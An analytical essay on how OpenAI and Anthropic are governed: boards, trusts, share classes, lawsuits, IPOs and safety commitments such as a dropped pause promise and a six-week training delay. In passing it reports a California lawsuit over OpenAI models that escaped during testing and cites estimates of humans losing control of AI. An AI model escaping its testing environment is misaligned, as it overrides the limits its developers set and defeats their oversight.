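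The agreement with California refers to a "current" director of the nonprofit, which could mean that someone already on both boards had to give up a company seat. Delaware asked only for two directors who do not serve on the company's board. Appointing a newcomer meets Delaware's condition and was probably better for oversight than having an existing director leave the company's board, but nine of the eleven directors still serve on both boards.

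Christiano is unusually worried about AI for someone in such a position. In his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board* (2026), he estimated a 4 percent risk that people permanently lose control of AI over the next year, and a 15 percent risk over the next three years. He does not think the industry, including OpenAI, is on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level. He also wrote that he owns no OpenAI shares. Other safety researchers will think less of him if he approves something reckless, and in the theory of Dewatripont and colleagues, a professional reputation of this kind can protect a goal that outsiders cannot measure.

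Some of those researchers already do. One commenter on Christiano's statement resigned from a shared research centre in protest and argued that AI companies have captured much of the safety field. Another pointed out that most of the danger comes from training models and running them internally, which a power over releases does not cover. Christiano asked readers to judge OpenAI by behaviour and results that outsiders can verify, but there is still very little of either for the committee he has joined.

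In November OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would examine its models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. If the SSC sees their findings before the managers choose a release date, it will depend less on what those managers tell it.

### Why Musk v. Altman settled so little

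Musk gave OpenAI about $38 million in its early years, left its board in 2018 and later founded a competitor, xAI. He sued Altman and OpenAI, arguing among other things that they had breached a charitable trust. When people donate to a charity for a stated purpose, the law can treat the money as held only for that purpose. Musk said that his donations were meant for a nonprofit that would develop AI for everyone, and that OpenAI had used them to build a business for investors.

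The case went to trial in federal court in California in spring 2026 and ended in May, when the court dismissed Musk's claims because he had filed them too late. A plaintiff has only a few years to sue after he discovers a wrong or should have discovered it. Musk filed his federal case in August 2024, more than five years after OpenAI had openly created its for-profit subsidiary and taken Microsoft's money.

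That finding concerns timing, and the court never decided whether OpenAI held its assets in trust for the public or whether the move to a for-profit business broke such a trust. OpenAI won the case, but the court did not approve what it did. The trial was still useful to the public because it produced Kolter's and Taylor's accounts of the nonprofit.

### Who can still enforce the mission

The attorneys general of Delaware and California have legal rights over OpenAI that members of the public do not. Under Delaware law, the state's attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, and the Delaware Department of Justice describes OpenAI's beneficiaries as "all of humanity". California's attorney general supervises charities that hold assets in the state. Both can act if the Foundation's directors neglect their duties. California can also take disputes about the 2025 agreement to a court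 in San Francisco, and OpenAI cannot end that agreement without the state's consent.

California has its own reasons to be lenient with OpenAI. The agreement mentions thousands of jobs and more than $1 billion a year in economic benefits, and its first commitment is that OpenAI will keep its headquarters in the state. The official who enforces the safety mission therefore works for a government that wants the company to prosper there. The Minerals Management Service had a similar but more severe conflict.

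Bonta still sued both the Foundation and the company over the Hugging Face attack, on 16 November 2026. In the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, he alleges that an internal culture of putting growth and speed before safety made the attack predictable, and that OpenAI obstructed his investigation. OpenAI replied that the state has singled it out over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

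Bonta based the case on California's laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances. These laws also apply to companies with no charitable mission, so a victory might not establish what the Foundation owes the public. The fines could be small. At $2,500 per violation per defendant, 80 incidents would cost OpenAI and the Foundation $400,000 together, although a court might count violations differently. Bonta's request for court orders and the surrender of profits matters more than the fines.

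### The planned share sale

In June 2026 OpenAI announced that it had confidentially filed for an initial public offering but had not decided on a date (Wehner, 2026, *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*). In August its finance chief told employees that it would be a public company in 2027 or sooner.

A stock market listing would make the financial cost of caution more visible. Nobody can now say how a safety delay affects OpenAI's value, but once the shares trade every day, the price may fall within minutes of an announcement, and employees and directors will see the loss. Outsiders would learn more, though, because a listed company must tell investors about important events. A long delay to a major model would probably appear in its filings.

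More stockholders could also sue if OpenAI listed its shares. Stockholders of an unlisted Delaware public benefit corporation can sue over the directors' duty to balance profit and public benefit only if they hold at least 2 percent of the shares, worth about $17 billion at OpenAI's March valuation. In a listed company, $2 million worth is enough. Some would sue because the company was too reckless and others because it was too cautious, though the rule that only the mission counts in safety decisions should help directors against those who wanted less caution.

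The Foundation could use the sale to reduce its conflict of interest. If it sold part of its stake and invested the money elsewhere, as UL's nonprofit can do with the proceeds of its own share sale, its grants would depend less on OpenAI's success. It would keep its power to appoint directors, because that power comes from the special shares, not the size of its stake.

Investors may want those special shares eliminated or their rights reduced. Under the agreement with California, the Foundation's board makes any decision to give them up. Nine of that board's eleven members also sit on the company's board. OpenAI must notify the attorney general 21 days before the Foundation consents to a change that materially weakens those rights, which would give California time to decide whether to fight it.

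## Anthropic: a trust that elects directors

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, while OpenAI is still considering a stock-market listing. The Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), the body charged with protecting Anthropic's mission, kept the right to elect most of the company's directors. But Anthropic also gave its seven founders new voting power for the listing, some of which they can use against the trust.

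### The 2023 design

When Anthropic announced the trust in 2023, it argued that ordinary company law neglects people who have no contract with a company. Customers and suppliers can negotiate terms, but a member of the public whom a dangerous AI model might harm cannot. Public benefit status lets directors consider that person's interests but gives them little incentive to do so, because only stockholders can elect, remove or sue them. Anthropic therefore made the trust a stockholder with almost no financial stake. The trust holds a special class of stock, Class T, whose only real use is to elect and remove directors.

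An ordinary trust has beneficiaries who can go to court if the trustees neglect them. The LTBT is a purpose trust, which serves an aim instead of particular people. Its purpose mirrors the company's, so the trustees must weigh the public's interests as well as stockholders' financial interests. OpenAI's directors, in contrast, may consider only the mission when they decide on safety.

Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their successors after consulting the company's directors and chief executive. Morley and colleagues add that the trustees can request any information they reasonably need, though the company may withhold some of it, for example to protect customers' secrets.

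One of the first trustees was Paul Christiano, who now sits on OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of a TechCrunch report, the trustees in October 2026 were the global health specialist Neil "Buddy" Shah, the former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke, the national security expert Richard Fontaine and the physicist Christopher Stubbs, with one place vacant. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks this group looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. That seems fair, since none of the four is known mainly for work on AI safety. Approving a reckless model would therefore hurt their professional reputations less than it would hurt an AI safety researcher's.

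The trust was to elect one of five directors at first, and three as time passed or the company raised more money. By April 2026 the board had seven seats, and the trust had filled four of them. It lost this majority within weeks. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reports that Jay Kreps, one of the trust's appointees, resigned in May and that his seat was still empty in late October. That left three trust appointees and three other directors. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie, so for about five months the trust had left the deciding vote with the person it most needs to oversee.

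### What the share-sale filing changed

Anthropic filed its plans for the listing on 26 October 2026. They included five classes of common stock, only one of them for sale to the public, as Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, points out. Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, describes what each class does:

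| Class | Main holders | Financial stake | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors | Yes | One vote per share |
| N | Strategic partners | Yes | None |
| F | The seven founders, through a joint company | None to speak of | 50.1 percent of general shareholder votes |
| T | The trust | None | Elects most directors |
| E | Employees | None to speak of | Votes on certain protections |

The founders keep their 50.1 percent however many Class A shares Anthropic sells, so raising money does not weaken their control. If most of them cannot agree on how to vote, their votes generally follow those of the Class A holders. The founders had never had extra votes, according to The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*.

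The board has seven seats, as before, but Anthropic changed how people get them. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, describes the new rules, and loops the old ones:

| Who fills the seat | Before the listing | Since the listing |
|---|---|---|
| The trust alone | 4 | 3 |
| The trust, with the consent of the board's nominating committee | 0 | 1 |
| Common shareholders, among whom the founders now hold 50.1 percent | 2 | 3 |
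| Holders of voting preferred shares | 1 | 0 |

The trust therefore can no longer freely choose the director who decides a split vote. Suppose the founders want to release a model and the trustees think it needs three more months of testing. The trustees can replace three directors with people who share their view. To get a fourth vote, they may have to remove or appoint the seventh director, which requires the consent of a committee that the founders are expected to control. If the committee refuses, the company's employees vote, according to 凤凰网.

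Daniela Amodei, the company's president and the chief executive's sister, sits on that committee. Nasdaq normally requires independent directors for this job but exempts a "controlled company". KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic qualifies because the trust controls the board. The trust's control therefore allows a founder to help decide whether to block the trust's choice.

### Changing the trust or taking it to court

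The 2023 design let a large enough supermajority of stockholders change the trust without the trustees' consent. In AI Lab Watch's *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, a critic objected that nobody could assess this "failsafe" without knowing how large the supermajority had to be and who held the votes.

With the listing, dissolving the trust now takes the approval of all seven founders and a majority of voting shareholders, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). The trust is much safer from investors as a result, because any one founder can block them, but it is less safe from the founders themselves. If their 50.1 percent counts towards the shareholder majority, the seven together could dissolve the trust without any other shareholder's support.

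Very few people can sue to make the trustees do their job. The trustees themselves, the company and the founders' joint company can, but Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, explains that other shareholders must hold at least 10 percent of the voting power, not counting the founders' special share, for a year before they sue and throughout the case. In a company worth more than $1 trillion, that could mean owning shares worth tens of billions of dollars. The trust is not a charity, so state attorneys general cannot enforce its purpose as they can the OpenAI Foundation's. If the trustees and the founders agreed to ignore a danger, probably nobody seeking to protect the public would have the right to object in court.

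### No role in running the company

In the filing, Anthropic says the trust has no authority over daily management or strategy. The trust can stop company decisions only in a few cases, although a Wall Street Journal article, published in German as Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), had said a few days before the filing that it could stop them. The trust receives advance notice of certain steps, such as the transfer of a very capable model to someone else, but it then has to act through the directors it elected, who do not have to obey it.

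The company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its main set of rules for dangerous models, gives the trust one direct veto. Normally the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a model's risks are acceptable. But Sharma reports that the board and the trust must both approve the risk report when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic's model adds little danger because other companies' models are dangerous anyway.

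That is a good place for a veto. In Falk and colleagues' mouse experiment, people were more willing to do harm when they thought somebody else would do it anyway. The trustees have no money at stake, so they should find this argument less tempting than the company's managers do. Still, they can judge it only when the managers admit to relying on it, whereas OpenAI's committee can halt any release.

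### Refusing the Pentagon's terms

Anthropic had a contract worth up to $200 million with the US Defense Department. It wanted to keep its bans on using its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. The department refused to accept any restrictions beyond those in law. In February 2026 the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, set a deadline and threatened to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which would keep military contractors from using Claude in their defense work. Amodei publicly refused. On 27 February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that he would apply the label.

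Hegseth had made the threat in advance, so Anthropic's leaders knew they were risking a lot of money. The contract was small, but the company's finance chief told a court in March that the label could cut 2026 revenue by billions of dollars. This makes the refusal Anthropic's best-documented costly choice.

The refusal hurt the business less than they had feared. Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store within days. Mowshowitz puts the company's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion, so the label did not cripple the business, although revenue might have been higher without it. None of this was predictable in February, so the refusal still counts as a choice to put revenue at risk.

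A federal court in California ruled on 27 August that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. But on 25 September an appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation, made under a different law. It accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. The Next Web reported in October that Anthropic had asked the full court to rehear the case, and the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer wrote in mid-November that the ruling still stood.

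There is no public sign that the trust played a part in the refusal. Its appointees did not yet hold a majority of the board seats, and the founders did not yet have their special share. Anthropic also did not need its status as a public benefit corporation to refuse, because courts would let an ordinary board turn down a customer too. The most likely explanation is the leaders' convictions. Commercial sense may have helped, since good AI researchers are scarce and some might have left a company that gave in.

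The refusal shows that Anthropic's leaders would give up a customer and risk much more, but not that they would fall behind a competitor for the sake of safety, since they could keep building models and selling them to everyone else.

### The promise to pause

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, committed the company to pause training more powerful models if it could not put the necessary safeguards in place in time. The third version, published on 24 February 2026, three days before the deadline ran out, dropped this as a unilateral commitment. Under the new policy, Anthropic would delay development only if its leaders believed both that it was ahead of its competitors and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Jared Kaplan, a founder and the company's chief science officer, told TIME that it would help nobody if Anthropic stopped while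 others went ahead.

The old rule was meant to keep safeguards ahead of capabilities. Anthropic never had to pause under it, so nobody knows how much keeping the promise would have hurt the company. A pause of several months could have been ruinous for a company competing with OpenAI and Google. The board could change the policy and only had to consult the trust.

Kaplan's argument is serious because less careful competitors might build the same dangerous models anyway. But it would also justify Anthropic taking almost any step that a competitor is about to take. Anthropic knew about competition when it made the promise in 2023, although it may have hoped that governments or other companies would have adopted similar rules by now.

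Anthropic announced the change and gave its reasons, so it was at least partly an open decision rather than drift. It also added some safeguards, including regular public reports on risk. The direction of the change is more worrying, because it removed the one commitment that might have forced the company to fall behind its competitors. Anthropic had made a smaller change of the same kind in May 2025, about a week before it released the first model that required its stricter level of security. It narrowed that security standard so that it no longer required protection against model theft by certain employees. Both changes had plausible reasons, and both made it easier for the company to keep developing and releasing models.

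The trust could have objected publicly or replaced the directors it had elected. It is not known to have done either. It may have negotiated the veto described above in exchange, but nobody outside the company can tell.

### A six-week delay

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. Smaller-scale research continues. The company has also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve, and it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable.

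This went further than Mowshowitz had expected in October, when he concluded from the filing that Anthropic would slow down only if the whole industry did. He also took the filing to mean that the company would lose to its rivals unless it used AI to build better AI. The 14-day wait therefore slightly hinders a central part of the business plan.

Anthropic can probably afford the pretraining delay. Its existing models still earn about $1.3 billion a week at the third quarter's rate, and it can use the idle chips for other work. If the next model would have raised revenue by 10 percent, releasing it six weeks later would cost around $800 million, less than 1 percent of what Anthropic had just raised from investors. Holding back finished models may cost more, because customers could be paying for them now.

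The benefit may be small too. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in December that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. A six-week delay could plausibly have so small an effect if competitors keep training and much of Anthropic's own research continues. Such forecasts are very uncertain, but even if this one is too low by a factor of five, the delay would postpone those capabilities by only about two weeks. The delay could be more useful for giving Anthropic time to secure its computers before they hold a more dangerous model, or for setting an example to competitors.

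Again, the trust has no known role in the decision. Amodei had promised on the day of the listing to take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that the company's systems were safe, and he announced the delay eleven days later. His own convictions explain the delay well. The company also had plenty of cash, and California had just sued OpenAI over models that escaped during testing, which may have made the delay easier. A careful competitor might well have wanted better security at that moment for purely commercial reasons.

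### Whether the founders or the trust protect the mission

In all three cases, the visible decisions came from Anthropic's executives and board. This favours the view that the leaders' convictions matter more than the trust. But the trust is supposed to work by choosing directors, and outsiders cannot see how those directors changed a discussion or what managers never proposed because they expected a refusal. The public record so far might look similar whether the trust worked perfectly or did nothing.

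Supporters of founder control can point to the Pentagon dispute, in which the founders accepted a large commercial risk. Their special share now prevents ordinary shareholders from electing directors who would avoid such risks. It also blocks the takeovers that cause what Hart and Zingales call amoral drift, because no bidder can win control by buying Class A shares.

The same people gave up the promise to pause in the same week, which shows the weakness of this arrangement. A structure that depends on their judgement offers little protection if they misjudge a risk or slowly change their minds, and the trust exists for those cases. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School, quoted by NPR, thinks founders and employees could ally against the trustees in a dispute over whether to delay a model, and "neutralize their control rights". Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told Ortutay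 that trustees who disagree with their directors would have to go to the trouble of removing them, and might not be able to remove a majority.

The founders' share is also temporary. It lapses once most of them have left, and the board then divides into three groups with staggered three-year terms, which slows a hostile takeover. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run the company from then on. If so, founder control only delays the trust's authority, but the most dangerous decisions about AI may come while the founders are still there.

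Anthropic argues that the conflict is smaller than this suggests. In 2023 it called public benefit and commercial success "often strongly synergistic". It needs revenue to build the advanced models it uses for safety research, and it hopes that commercial success will push competitors to copy its precautions. Morley and colleagues write that its founders also believe safety and profit go together. Customers may well pay more for a model they trust with private data, in which case safety work would help bring in revenue, as it does at UL Solutions.

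If this is right, Anthropic should keep many of its safety practices even without a trust, but those practices are weak evidence of what it would sacrifice for safety. The surge in downloads after the Pentagon dispute fits the argument, but the end of the promise to pause does not. Anthropic said it dropped the promise because less careful competitors would get ahead. If customers rewarded caution enough to make up for lost time, Anthropic could have kept the promise and let those competitors lose business.

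Competition could also weaken the demand for caution. Sarah Kreps, a technology policy professor at Cornell, told Ortutay that Chinese open models may answer questions that Anthropic's models refuse, and wondered whether American companies would then rethink some of their limits.

### Since the listing

Anthropic's public offering raised $81.3 billion and a private placement raised another $26 billion, according to NPR. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports the company's estimate that it will keep about $117 billion after costs, a figure that probably includes proceeds from extra shares sold to the banks that ran the sale. The shares sold for $83 and closed at $88.91 on their second day.

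So much cash makes it easier to pay for a delay. But Hoffman, Gold and Goswami (2026), in *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses*, report that Anthropic has also committed to $417 billion in future leases for computers and infrastructure, more than three times what the company raised. It will owe this money whether or not a model is ready to sell. Sharma suggests that before approving a launch, boards should work out how a 90-day delay would affect cash, customers and pay.

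Suppliers have gained a larger financial interest in Anthropic's growth. Google bought about $10 billion of shares in the private sale, and Broadcom bought about $1 billion. Strategic partners mostly hold non-voting shares, which give them little formal control, but they have other kinds of influence. Rijo (2026) found in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets. If a safety delay made Anthropic miss such a target, the company might lose the money when it needed it most.

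The listing also required Anthropic to publish the trust agreement, which loops and other outsiders had been asking for. Anthropic must now report its finances, and Gadinis expects investors' questions to bring out more information. The trustees have not published an account of what they have asked the company to do.

The biggest change may be among the staff. NPR puts each founder's stake at more than $20 billion. The founders have promised to give away 80 percent of their wealth, which would leave each with about $4 billion. The company's 5,300 employees hold an estimated $232 billion of shares, or about $44 million each on average (around $17 million if the total includes the founders' shares). Employees other than the founders could sell up to a tenth of their shares on the first day of trading. If a long delay took 5 percent off the share price, the average employee would lose between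 about $900,000 and $2.2 million on paper. These employees would vote if the founders' committee rejected the trust's choice for the seventh seat.
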